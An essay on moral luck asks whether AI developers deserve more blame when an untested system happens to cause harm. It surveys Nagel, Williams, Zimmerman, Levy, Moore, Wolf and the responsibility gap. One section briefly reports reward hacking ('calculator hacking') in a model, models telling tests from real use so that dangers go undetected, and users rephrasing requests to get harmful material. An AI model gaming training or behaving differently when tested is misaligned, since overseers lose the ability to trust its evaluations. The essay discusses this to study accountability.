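# Should Blame for What AI Systems Do Depend on Results Nobody Controlled?

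## Luck in results and three ways to judge a decision

Moral luck is the apparent fact that it can be right to praise or blame people for things that depend on factors beyond their control. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1979 essay *Moral Luck*. Two drivers have neglected to get their brakes checked. A child runs out in front of one of them, the car does not stop in time, and the child dies. The other driver gets home without incident. The first driver will feel to blame for the death, but would have felt only slightly to blame for neglecting the brakes had the road been empty. Yet both drivers were equally negligent, and neither controlled where the child would run.

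The same thing can happen to companies that build AI. Suppose two firms each make a health assistant from the same kind of language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more. Both planned to test how the assistant answers questions about drug doses, but they fell behind schedule and released it without the test. They had the same information and the same hope that it would be fine. A few weeks later, a user asks the first firm's assistant how much of a heart drug to take, is given a dose ten times too high, takes it and ends up in hospital. Nobody asks the second firm's assistant a question that triggers the error. Does the first firm deserve more blame than the second?

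### The control principle and four kinds of luck

The case is awkward because of a principle that seems obvious in the abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the control principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors within their control. It follows that two people should get the same assessment if they differ only in ways that neither of them controls. Many everyday reactions fit this principle. For example, if a woman steps on your toes, your anger tends to vanish once you learn that somebody pushed her.

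Many other reactions do not fit the control principle. Courts generally punish attempted murder less than murder, even when the victim survived only because a bird flew into the bullet's path. Nagel suggests that in such cases overall culpability roughly corresponds to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. The pattern can only be rough, because a literal product would assign no blame to the driver on the empty road, and Nagel thinks that driver deserves a little. Under this pattern the unlucky firm is much more culpable than the lucky one, whereas under the control principle they are equally culpable.

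Nagel distinguishes four ways luck affects moral judgment. Luck in results, also called resultant or outcome luck, is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether any user asks about the heart drug. Luck in circumstances is luck in the situations and choices a person faces. Suppose two engineers would both drop a safety test if a manager told them to, but only one has a manager who does. The other keeps a clean record because the situation never arises.

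Luck in character, or constitutive luck, covers temperament and dispositions. A head of research who is overconfident by nature may dismiss warnings that an anxious colleague would have followed up, and nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. If we judged the model itself, its whole character would be luck of this kind, since other people chose its training. Luck in prior causes is the problem of free will. The decision to drop the test had causes, which had their own causes, going back to before the firm's founders were born. Some philosophers think this last kind is redundant because luck in character and circumstances already covers it.

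The two firms in the example have the same character, circumstances and history by stipulation, so they differ only in their luck in results. Real firms always differ in at least one of the other three respects as well.

### Intention, process or result

One way to judge the firms is only by what their people were trying to do and why. Adam Smith held that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention behind an act, though he conceded that actual consequences sway nearly everyone's feelings. Judged by intention, the two firms come out the same, and rather well, because both wanted to ship on time and wished nobody harm. Both would deserve a harsher judgment if they had dropped the test to avoid creating evidence of a danger they already suspected.

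Judging by process means checking whether a firm took care in proportion to the risk it knew of or should have known of, whatever happened next. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) gives an example of why intentions may not be enough. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility for the injury by declining to think about what rocks do. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, separates two grades of such fault. A reckless person can foresee a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person does not consider a probable harm. Both firms had planned the dosing test and so presumably knew what it was for, which makes recklessness the likelier charge. Under either charge, the two firms get the same verdict, and it is harsher than if they were judged by their intentions. A careful firm that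 ran a sound test, found nothing wrong and still hurt someone would not be blamed.

Judging by result takes into account what actually happened, so it reaches different verdicts on the two firms, because one of them put a person in hospital. In its pure form, it would also rank a careful firm with an injured user below a careless firm without one. Nagel describes a milder form, in which results only aggravate an existing fault. A driver with sound brakes who kills a child through no fault of their own will feel terrible but has no reason for self-reproach. Bernard Williams, who coined the term "moral luck", called that feeling "agent-regret".

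Judging by results also doesn't require changing one's mind afterwards. Nagel imagines someone who has left a baby in a running bath and knows, while still on the stairs, that this was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not. The two firms could likewise have written down a verdict for each outcome on the day of release. Psychologists use a separate term, "outcome effect", for a difference in people's judgments caused only by how an action turned out, whether or not the difference is justified.

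### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing an answer, owing money

People who call the unlucky firm "more responsible" may mean several things, not all of which conflict with the control principle. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which separates causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

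Causing a harm is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues define a cause of a harm as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that harm. The assistant's release, the user's question and the assistant's answer all meet this definition. The dropped test counts only if running it would have exposed the error. An AI system can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be to blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that it cannot be liable, because no legal system counts it as a legal person. They treat causing a harm as necessary but far from sufficient for being to blame for it. People confuse the two so readily that NHS England, which runs England's health service, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether.

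On Porter and colleagues' conditions, a firm deserves blame for a harm if it was a cause, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. When an AI system causes harm and nobody meets conditions like these, philosophers call it a responsibility gap. Ignorance is normally an excuse, but *Bad, mad, and cooked* makes an exception for people whose own actions kept them from being informed. Skipping a safety test is a clear example of such an action.

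"More blame" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers distinguish being to blame for more things from being more to blame. On their view, both firms are to blame for skipping a test, and the unlucky firm is also to blame for an injury, but neither firm is worse than the other.

Answerability is a lighter burden than blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats it as being open to a demand for one's reasons. Its running example is the leader of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If the secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the colleague who wrote it can demand an explanation from the leader. The leader can offer a justification, showing that nothing was wrong with the secretary's instructions, or an excuse, admitting that something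 was wrong with them but showing why blame would still be unfair. If neither is available, the leader is open to blame.

Baum and colleagues hold that this duty to answer applies even without fault, because whoever releases such an agent had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. By the same reasoning, a careful developer whose system hurts someone anyway owes its user an explanation but deserves no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, holding that a person is not answerable for unforeseeable harm.

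*What's my role?* (2024) separates legal liability, which includes having to pay compensation, from moral responsibility, which includes deserving blame. It also points out that someone can be vicariously responsible for a harm without having contributed to it. The usual example is an employer, who can be liable for wrongs that employees commit. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured user would have to show that the firm owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. The lucky firm pays no compensation under either rule, because nobody got hurt. So one can consistently think that the two firms deserve the same blame and that only one of them owes compensation.

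### Where a developer's control runs out

A driver controls the brakes but not what the child does, while it is harder to say what an AI developer controls, partly because nobody writes out in advance what a language model will do. Porter and colleagues describe such systems as under-specified, meaning that they learn to achieve goals without explicit instructions, which makes their outputs less certain than those of ordinary software. Training can leave a model with habits that no one chose. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a habit the company named "calculator hacking". It was a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by using a shortcut its designers did not intend.

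How much of this is luck depends on what a developer could have found out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. This audit would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often known faults would occur, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for a later model, GPT-5.4, involved calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to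 fix. Once developers have a check that exposes a habit, failing to notice it looks more like bad process and less like bad luck.

Developers have even less say over the setting in which people use a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that people often use technology in ways its designers did not foresee. Harm may also require several things to go wrong at once. The entry's classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played a part, and any one of them alone might have killed nobody. Likewise, the unlucky firm's assistant might have done no damage in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose. Testing before release reduces this uncertainty,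 but less than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Other people's inputs are another source of luck. Users can sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. These attacks succeed less often than they used to, but Bengio and colleagues still describe the success rate as relatively high. A developer can't control who will try them, but it can foresee that somebody will, and foresight is what matters when judging a decision by its process. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* similarly argues that civilian developers bear some responsibility for military uses of their systems, including uses they never wanted, because such uses are reasonably foreseeable.

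Finally, the output itself depends partly on chance. Language models usually choose each next word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a number called the seed fixes the particular draw. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a test in which four small open models each received 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five seeds. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Some of that variation is noise in the labelling. In the one model Larsen examined most closely, the variation was concentrated in borderline requests, especially those for copyrighted text, while replies about self-harm hardly varied. The percentages may not carry over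 to much larger models. Still, the two firms' assistants could have received the same dosing question, word for word, and only one of them might have given the dangerous figure.

A firm influences how likely its model is to give a dangerous answer, and it has some influence over how many questions the model answers. Suppose each dosing question carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer. The chance that at least one user gets such an answer is about 10% after ten thousand questions and 99.995% after a million. At that scale, luck has almost no effect on whether the model will give a dangerous answer, only on who receives it and whether that person acts on it.

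## Philosophical arguments over whether results change blame

An AI firm with a million users can be almost sure of giving somebody a dangerous answer, but whether that person acts on it is a matter of chance. Philosophers have argued since 1976 over whether this sort of chance should affect blame. That year, Bernard Williams published "Moral Luck" and Thomas Nagel published a reply with the same title. Nagel wrote mainly about how we judge other people, while Williams was more interested in how people look back on their own decisions, which makes his paper harder to fit into the debate that followed.

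### Nagel's slide from results to character

Nagel begins with the control principle and takes away, one after another, the things that people don't control. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve moral praise or blame only for what they control.
2. Nobody fully controls how an action turns out, so we should judge the choice and ignore the results.
3. Nobody fully controls their own temperament, which influences what they choose, so we should ignore that too.
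4. Nobody fully controls the situations they face. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never taken power. So we should ignore circumstances as well.
5. That leaves a bare act of will, which has causes of its own going back beyond anything the person controlled.
6. So there is nothing left to judge.

Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink to an "extensionless point".

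Many people accept step 2 and want to stop there, as Adam Smith did when he placed all blame in the intention. But the reason for ignoring results applies equally to intentions. Nagel borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who noted that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision just as something outside the person can interfere with a bullet. Likewise, a manager who would have cancelled the dosing test might have been off sick on the day of the decision.

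The obvious response is to reject step 1 and look for a narrower rule, since a rule implying that nobody deserves blame for anything may be wrong. Nagel thinks this overlooks how particular cases support the rule. When somebody points out a new way in which a person lacked control, that lack of control itself seems relevant to whether the person is to blame. He compares the problem to scepticism about knowledge, where applying our ordinary standards for checking beliefs without stopping seems to leave us knowing nothing.

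Another response is to "brazen it out" and accept that results affect blame. The murderer's bullet could have missed, but it didn't, so he committed murder and we blame him for murder. Nagel's only objection is that this doesn't explain why it ever seemed necessary to discount luck. He thinks the problem may have no solution, because we can't help seeing people, including ourselves, as the source of their actions, but we also can't deny that actions are events with causes like any others.

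This is a problem for anyone who thinks the two firms with the untested health assistants deserve equal and substantial blame. The reason for ignoring the patient in hospital may also excuse the overconfident founder and the engineer with a bad boss. Most of the later arguments are attempts to limit how far this reasoning extends, or to avoid relying on it at all.

### Williams's painter and his lorry driver

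Williams's paper, reproduced in its 1981 version on the website Information Philosopher, is about a painter he calls Gauguin, though he doesn't keep strictly to the historical facts. Other people have pressing claims on this man, which he takes seriously but abandons to live as a painter. When he makes this choice, he can't know whether he has the gift. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice, and that if Gauguin turns out to be a bad painter, he has no basis for thinking he was justified.

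Williams considers whether a moral rule could have settled the matter in advance. A rule that lets great artists neglect other people's claims wouldn't help Gauguin, because he can't yet tell whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced of their own greatness would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. The rule could require the conviction to be reasonable, but it is hard to say what would make it so, and Williams asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

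Suppose Gauguin is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. Other people's loss was then for nothing, but Williams argues that the injury doesn't show Gauguin was wrong to go. Only failing as a painter would show that. Williams calls the injury extrinsic luck because it comes from outside the project, and he calls the luck of turning out to have talent intrinsic.

The founder of an AI company who releases a risky product in the hope of doing enormous good may feel like this Gauguin. Two of Williams's other remarks weaken the comparison. Even if Gauguin succeeds, the people he abandoned have no duty to accept his justification. And a trustee who gambles with children's money does wrong even if the gamble pays off and the children keep the winnings. A firm that skips a safety test is gambling with its users' health, so it looks more like the trustee.

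Nagel objected that the Gauguin example isn't about morality. If success wouldn't let Gauguin justify himself to others, then his relief at succeeding is just a strong feeling about his life, which needn't be a moral one. Williams replied that an action can be justified and still leave someone with a fair complaint, as when politicians cheat or injure a few people for a result the rest of us have good reason to welcome. But he allowed that perhaps we should concede Nagel's point. In that case, he thought, we should ask why moral justification is supposed to matter more than every other kind.

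In a 1993 postscript, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams separated morality, which by its nature excludes luck, from ethics, the wider question of how to live. He thought morality could keep luck out, but only by giving up its claim to be the most important thing in life. His settled view was therefore closer to denying that results change moral blame, though many readers have taken him to be saying that they do.

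Williams's other example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel agent-regret, which even a passenger in the cab will not. People will try to comfort him by moving him towards the passenger's point of view, and Williams thinks they are right to try, but they would have some doubt about a driver who got there too easily. Agent-regret differs from ordinary regret partly because it includes a wish to make up for the harm.

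Williams offers a test for telling agent-regret from the mere recognition that somebody ought to pay. If the driver's unease would end once he learned that an insurance company had compensated the victim and someone else had paid the premiums, then he was thinking of the accident as a cost to be allocated and did not feel agent-regret. By this test, an engineer on a careful team might feel agent-regret after a patient dies, still wanting to meet the family long after the insurer has paid, without anyone having to think the engineer was to blame.

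### More things to answer for, or more blame

*Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm* (Tiffany 2023) illustrates the problem with two people who try to kill Eve. Villanelle shoots her dead, while Oxana fails. It seems clear that Villanelle is to blame for killing Eve, and this seems to imply that she would be less to blame if Eve had lived, even though only luck separates her from Oxana.

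Michael Zimmerman denies that being to blame for more things makes someone more to blame. He calls the first the scope of responsibility and the second its degree, a distinction that came up earlier in the case of the two firms. In his view, Villanelle's blame has a larger scope than Oxana's because only Villanelle is to blame for a death, but both are to blame to the same degree.

People who are to blame for more things are usually worse, as a critic may point out, but they have usually also made more bad choices. Someone who tells ten lies has decided ten times to lie. Villanelle and Oxana each made one decision, as did each of the two firms, so the longer list of harms doesn't show that one agent is worse than the other.

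Zimmerman extends his argument from luck in results to luck in circumstances. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, George kills Henry after Henry insults him, while Georg, who is deaf, never hears Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that if Georg would freely have killed Henrik had he heard them, he is exactly as blameworthy as George. Georg neither killed nor tried to kill Henrik, so the scope of his responsibility is zero, but its degree is the same as George's. Zimmerman thus extends the argument as Nagel does, but concludes that nearly everybody deserves blame or praise for what they would have done in situations that never arose, rather than that nobody deserves blame.

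Some critics of Zimmerman's view doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done. Others find it incoherent to be to blame without being to blame for anything. Nathan Hanna's counterexample is Jenny, who lives in an isolated utopia and has never needed to develop the strength to resist a tyrant. She would have collaborated if she had lived in something like Nazi Germany. Hanna finds it hard to believe, as most people would, that she is as culpable as a real collaborator. Zimmerman himself concedes that he may not be able to remove luck entirely, because some traits may be so essential to a person that it makes no sense to ask what the same person would have done without them.

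But these objections all concern Georg and Jenny, who never did anything, so they don't affect the claim about Villanelle and Oxana. Someone can accept Zimmerman's view of the two firms and reject the rest if they can explain why the control principle applies to results but not to circumstances.

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor also defend the view that luck cannot affect how blameworthy a person is. David Enoch, writing alone in 2019, gave the example of a basketball coach who must choose who takes the last shot with the scores level. Whether the choice was rational depends on what the coach knew, not on whether the shot goes in. So we already make at least one kind of judgment that doesn't depend on results. Enoch argues that moral judgment can work the same way, and that we have a reason to want it to. We care about how people will behave next time, and how well they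 acted in the circumstances they faced is a better guide to that than how things turned out.

One reply is that people do use past results to predict future behaviour, sensibly or not. Williams would also have resisted the comparison, because he thought that even the rational justification of Gauguin's choice depended on the result. But Gauguin staked the whole meaning of his life on a project he could try only once. For ordinary repeated decisions, Williams accepted that people can stand by good reasoning that led to a bad result. Releasing software is much more like coaching than like Gauguin's choice, because a firm will make the same kind of decision again in a few months.

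### The many assassins

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, argues against result luck by asking how much each person contributed to a result. In one of his cases, Suzy is the only assassin, and she kills her victim with one shot. In another, a great many assassins, unaware of one another, all fire at a victim protected by a kind of electromagnetic field. It takes a great many bullets to get through the field, though for all each assassin knows, one is enough. The victim dies.

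Demirtas argues that if causing a death makes a person more blameworthy, the added blame should grow with the person's share in causing it, so a tiny share should add only a tiny amount. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends result luck, has suggested that someone who merely attempts murder is half as blameworthy as a murderer. If blame rises from there in proportion to each person's share of the killing, and the field takes a thousand bullets to defeat, then Suzy is 100% blameworthy and each of the thousand assassins is about 50.05% blameworthy. Demirtas finds this unacceptable because each assassin set out to kill an innocent person and did so.

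Demirtas gives three answers to the objection that the thousand aren't murderers because no single bullet would have killed anyone. First, in a variant of the case there is no field, and any one bullet would have been enough. By some measures each assassin still contributed almost nothing, since the victim would have died without that assassin's shot. Second, he imagines a man who wants to push a woman off a cliff but can't manage it alone. A large bird flies into her head, she loses her balance, and he gives her a slight push. The bird contributed most to her fall, but the man is still a murderer. Third, if two people beat someone to death together, both are murderers even if neither could have done it alone. Demirtas thinks it would be arbitrary to draw a line somewhere between two killers and a great many.

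Demirtas argues that defenders of result luck contradict themselves. They start from the judgment that murderers are much worse than people who only attempt murder, but he thinks their view implies that some murderers are hardly worse at all. His argument assumes that if causing harm matters, causing more of it matters more, and he says it would be ad hoc to accept the first claim and reject the second. That seems hasty, because killing somebody could matter as a yes-or-no question, as breaking a promise does. Each of the thousand assassins would then be as bad as Suzy.

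Matthew Talbert argued in 2024 from similar cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers. Suppose that two assassins shoot a victim at the same time. In one version either shot would have killed, and in the other the victim is unusually hardy and only both shots together were enough. The version in which each assassin contributed more depends on one's theory of causation, since some theories measure contribution by the force a person supplies and others by whether the death would have happened anyway. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle this before we can say how blameworthy anyone is. If we needn't, he argues, then neither the contribution nor the death affects how blameworthy the assassins are. A defender of result luck could again reply that having killed is what matters, however each person's share is measured.

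The question of shares matters for AI because many people may each contribute a small part of a failure, through training data, a rushed test, a confusing interface or careless use. However, Demirtas limits his claims to individuals and excludes collective agents such as corporations, so his claims apply directly to the engineers who dropped the dosing test and only indirectly to the firm.

### Results as evidence about a person's state of mind

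Even if Zimmerman and Demirtas are right, they have to explain why almost everyone feels more anger at the driver who kills. Norvin Richards's 1986 explanation is that we rarely know exactly what another person intended or how little they cared, so what they did and what resulted are often our best evidence. A successful murderer was probably serious about it, whereas somebody whose attempt failed may have been half-hearted. On this view, luck affects the evidence we have about people but not what they deserve.

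In a well-known objection, philosophers stipulate that the two drivers had identical states of mind. The death then can't be evidence of anything further, yet it still seems to make a difference. Darren Domsky added that people react in the same way to their own conduct. A person who left the bath running, for example, does not need a baby's drowning as evidence of her own state of mind.

Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, tries to defend the explanation by asking how people came to have these reactions. He suggests that blame evolved to protect cooperation against cheats. Someone who cheats deliberately is likely to do it again, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, so our ancestors benefited from tracking what people wanted and believed. But cheats have good reason to claim that what they did was an accident. Since people who cause harm often mean to,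 a tendency to treat harm as a sign of bad intent would have caught many cheats.

Levy thinks this disposition works like a visual illusion, which persists after one has measured the lines. It responds to harm automatically, regardless of what we have learned from other sources, including a philosopher's stipulations and our knowledge of our own minds. That would explain why the feeling remains in the cases critics use against Richards. If Levy is right, we should ignore the feeling when we have better information about someone's state of mind, because harm is a substitute for that information.

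Levy instead bases blame on the likely consequences. Suppose two people drive home drunk and both slide on ice, but only one hits a child. If driving in that condition was likely to result in hitting someone, both deserve the heavy blame we are tempted to keep for the unlucky driver. If it was very unlikely, both deserve the lighter blame. In cases in between, one driver was unlucky to do so much damage and the other was lucky to do so little.

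Levy admits that his explanation, that harm makes us see a worse state of mind, is speculative. Hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more foreseeable once it has happened, might explain much of the effect of results on blame. He also considers it a powerful objection that people's judgments of whether an act was *wrong* depend much less on its results than their judgments of blame do. If harm made us see a worse state of mind, we would expect both judgments to shift. Levy replies that the two may come from separate mental processes, but admits that this reply isn't decisive. Some experiments on lucky and unlucky people support him.

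Levy's conclusion also assumes that blame should depend only on a person's state of mind, which no experiment can establish. Someone who thinks that harm matters in its own right will say that the reason our ancestors evolved to notice harm is different from the reason it deserves blame.

Levy's view has a practical use, whether or not one accepts the evolutionary story. An injury is a good reason to go through a firm's messages and test records, because it is some sign that people were careless. Once investigators have read those records, the injury adds little evidence about how careless anybody was. On his account, they should then judge the firm by its records and apply the same standard to a firm that was equally careless but hurt nobody, though in practice nobody opens the lucky firm's records.

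### Moore and Hartman in defence of result luck

Moore takes the reactions that Levy wants to explain away and treats them as evidence. We resent people more when they cause harm than when they nearly do, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. When we decide what to do, the possible consequences seem to affect how good or bad the choice would be. According to Moore, the best explanation of all this is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

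Whether it is the best explanation depends on how good the rival explanations are, and Levy's is a serious rival. Another objection to Moore's view comes from Steven Sverdlik, who argued in 1988 that it isn't obvious how anyone could give a positive theory of exactly how results change a person's moral standing. Moore suggests that an attempt is half as bad as a murder, but that figure doesn't explain how the result makes the difference.

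Moore argues that in everyday speech, calling something lucky means that it was freakish, or far from what normally happens, not merely that nobody controlled every condition for it. A gunman who fires at close range and hits wasn't lucky, even though he doesn't control the weather and a hurricane could have deflected the bullet. The result would be a matter of luck if the bullet really did blow off course. So Moore can agree that morality should be immune to luck, in the sense of freak events, and still count the ordinary results of what people do toward blame.

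On this view, the firm whose assistant put someone in hospital wasn't unlucky. People ask health assistants about heart drugs every day, and it isn't unusual for a patient to take the dose on the screen. If anything, the lucky firm's result was the unusual one. A defender of the control principle can accept this use of the word "luck" and still point out that neither firm controlled who asked what. Moore has shown only that we might have been relying on a different principle.

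Robert Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) argues that since we have to accept other kinds of moral luck, we should accept luck in results as well. This reverses Nagel's worry that rejecting luck in results would force us to reject every other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Hartman's example of three people who have each planned a murder and have one chance to carry it out. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird gets in the way of the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills the victim. Hartman says that if luck in circumstances counts, Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. But Off-Target resembles Bulls-Eye in the same way that Sneezy resembles Off-Target, with the same intention and plan. He concludes that there is good reason to think Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

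The argument's weak point is its claim about Sneezy. Someone can accept that luck in circumstances sometimes matters and still find Sneezy just as bad as Off-Target. A similar case among AI firms would be a third company that also decided to release its health assistant without the dosing test, but whose servers failed on launch day. If that company seems no better than the other two, the analogy fails. In cases where circumstances clearly seem to matter, such as Nagel's German who moved to Argentina before the Nazis came to power, the luckier person never formed a wicked plan, so the two people being compared do not look much like Off-Target and Bulls-Eye.

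Eduardo Rivera-López offers another argument for treating luck in circumstances differently from luck in results. He argues that we have to accept luck in circumstances because otherwise we couldn't hold anyone responsible for anything, but that we don't need to accept luck in results. Hartman replies that this assumes we should tolerate luck only where we need it, which is part of what he disputes.

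In *Drawing a Line*, Demirtas (2025) defends the view that luck in results doesn't change blame but other kinds of luck can, which he describes as the most popular position in the debate. He argues that only the other kinds can affect what makes a person responsible. An engineer's boss or temperament can influence the decision to drop a test, but the patient who takes the pills three weeks later can't. This seems the most natural place to stop Nagel's slide, which explains why so many people want to stop there. It won't persuade Moore or Hartman, who can reply that the harm, as well as the decision, is part of what makes the engineer responsible. Both sides accept that the harm comes after the decision, but they disagree about whether blame is for the decision alone.

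### Wolf's middle position

Susan Wolf thinks each side is partly right. In "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), she agrees that equal fault deserves equal blame, so an onlooker shouldn't blame a driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless driver who gets home. But she thinks the driver who killed the child ought to take it much more to heart. It would be true that the other driver was just as reckless, but we would still think something was wrong with a driver who calmly said so after killing a child.

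According to Wolf, they would lack a virtue that has no name. Someone with this virtue takes responsibility for their actions and the consequences, including consequences they aren't to blame for. She compares it to generosity because it involves being willing to give more than justice requires. This helps explain how we can criticise people for lacking it without thinking they deserved more blame to begin with. Similarly, we think less of a rich man who never gives anything away, even if he doesn't owe anybody money.

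Moore replies that Wolf's position is inconsistent. If it is appropriate for the unlucky driver to blame herself more, she presumably has more to blame herself for, and we have no good reason to deny that results matter. Wolf's defenders can answer that taking an event to heart isn't the same as judging oneself a worse person. The faultless lorry driver, for example, rightly feels terrible even though he has nothing to blame himself for. This answer works if the unlucky driver's additional feeling is something like agent-regret, but Moore's objection has force if the feeling is guilt.

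Domsky objects that Wolf describes only half of what people think. We want the driver who killed someone to feel worse, but we also judge her more blameworthy, and Wolf's virtue doesn't explain that judgment. Wolf could borrow the explanation from Richards or Levy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia presents the two strategies as tools that philosophers can combine. It also suggests that the mistake might arise because people easily confuse a legitimate demand that someone feel more responsible with a judgment that they are more to blame.

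Margaret Urban Walker goes further than Wolf, arguing in a 1991 paper that we wouldn't want to live among people who accepted responsibility only for what they controlled. They would be no help when a friend got ill, since nobody controls illness, and would leave others to do the caring and the cleaning up. Sceptics about moral luck reply that people can have a duty to help, or to reduce the risk of harm, without being more blameworthy when things go badly.

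Wolf's position fairly clearly implies that the firm whose assistant hurt someone should apologise to the patient, find out what went wrong and help with the recovery. This duty doesn't depend on what a court might order. The lucky firm has no injured patient to help, but it deserves the same blame for skipping the test. If it learns of the other firm's accident and carries on as before, it also becomes at fault for ignoring a warning.

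### Adding to a fault and creating one

Defenders of result luck may claim that a bad result makes an existing fault worse, or that it can make someone blameworthy who had done nothing wrong. People often treat these as the same claim, especially after a disaster, but arguments for one give little support to the other.

Moore and Hartman argue from examples of would-be murderers and reckless drivers, all of whom are at fault before anything happens. Michael Otsuka explicitly separates whether someone is to blame at all from how much blame they deserve. He holds that people can be blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame altogether. A careful driver who hits a dog that runs into the road couldn't have avoided the accident, so the driver isn't to blame. A reckless driver could have, and Otsuka thinks that someone who takes a risk they could have declined may deserve more blame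 if it turns out badly. Opponents can still reply, as Zimmerman does, that the bad result gives the reckless driver more things to be blamed for without making the driver more blameworthy.

Nagel's position is harder to classify. In cases of negligence, he describes bad results only as aggravating an existing fault, and he says that holding people morally to something like strict liability seems irrational. But he also discusses political decisions whose results nobody could be sure of. If the American Revolution had failed and brought worse repression, he writes, the attempt by Jefferson and Washington would still have been noble, but neither man could have escaped blaming himself for his part in the suffering of other Americans. This seems to be blame without any earlier fault. Results may also count in a person's favor, since Nagel thinks that success can justify a revolutionary, though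 he adds that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result could make them right.

| | Do results add blame to an existing fault? | Can results create blame without a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel | We judge as if they do, and cannot square this with the control principle | Not in accidents, but apparently in some political gambles |
| Williams | Not within morality, in his later view | No, but agent-regret is fitting |
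| Moore, Hartman | Yes | Their main cases all involve a fault |
| Otsuka | They can | No |
| Wolf | No, but the person should take the harm more to heart | No, though the same virtue applies |
| Zimmerman | No, they add only to what a person is to blame for | No |
| Enoch and Marmor | No | No |
| Richards, Levy | No, they are only evidence about state of mind | No |
| Demirtas | No | No |

The entries in the right-hand column nearly all agree, except for Nagel's revolutionaries. The revolutionaries knowingly staked other people's safety on an uncertain cause, and one could say they would have had to answer for taking that risk. They might seem to offer a precedent for an AI company that takes a large gamble with good motives and loses, but a developer who tested properly, found nothing and had no reason to expect trouble hasn't made a comparable gamble.

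Writers such as Tony Honoré and David Lewis have asked when the law may treat people differently because of results, but a legal rule that does so can be fair even if a bad result doesn't make anybody deserve more blame. So if an AI system injures someone although everybody involved took proper care, even the philosophers most willing to let results affect blame give little support to the idea that somebody must be to blame because somebody got hurt.

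## Whether AI causes harms that nobody can be blamed for

Many philosophers expect AI to make harm without blame much more common. Their argument predates today's language models. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias discussed neural networks, self-adjusting lifts and a robot dog, and concluded that sometimes we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what such machines do.

### Machines that keep learning

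Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. For Matthias, whoever has control is responsible, and having control includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

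Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in the building. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child. Better programming wouldn't remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

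The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that nobody wrote and that its makers can't foresee.
3. So neither its makers nor its users have enough control over what it does on a particular occasion.
4. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
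5. So nobody deserves blame for what it does.

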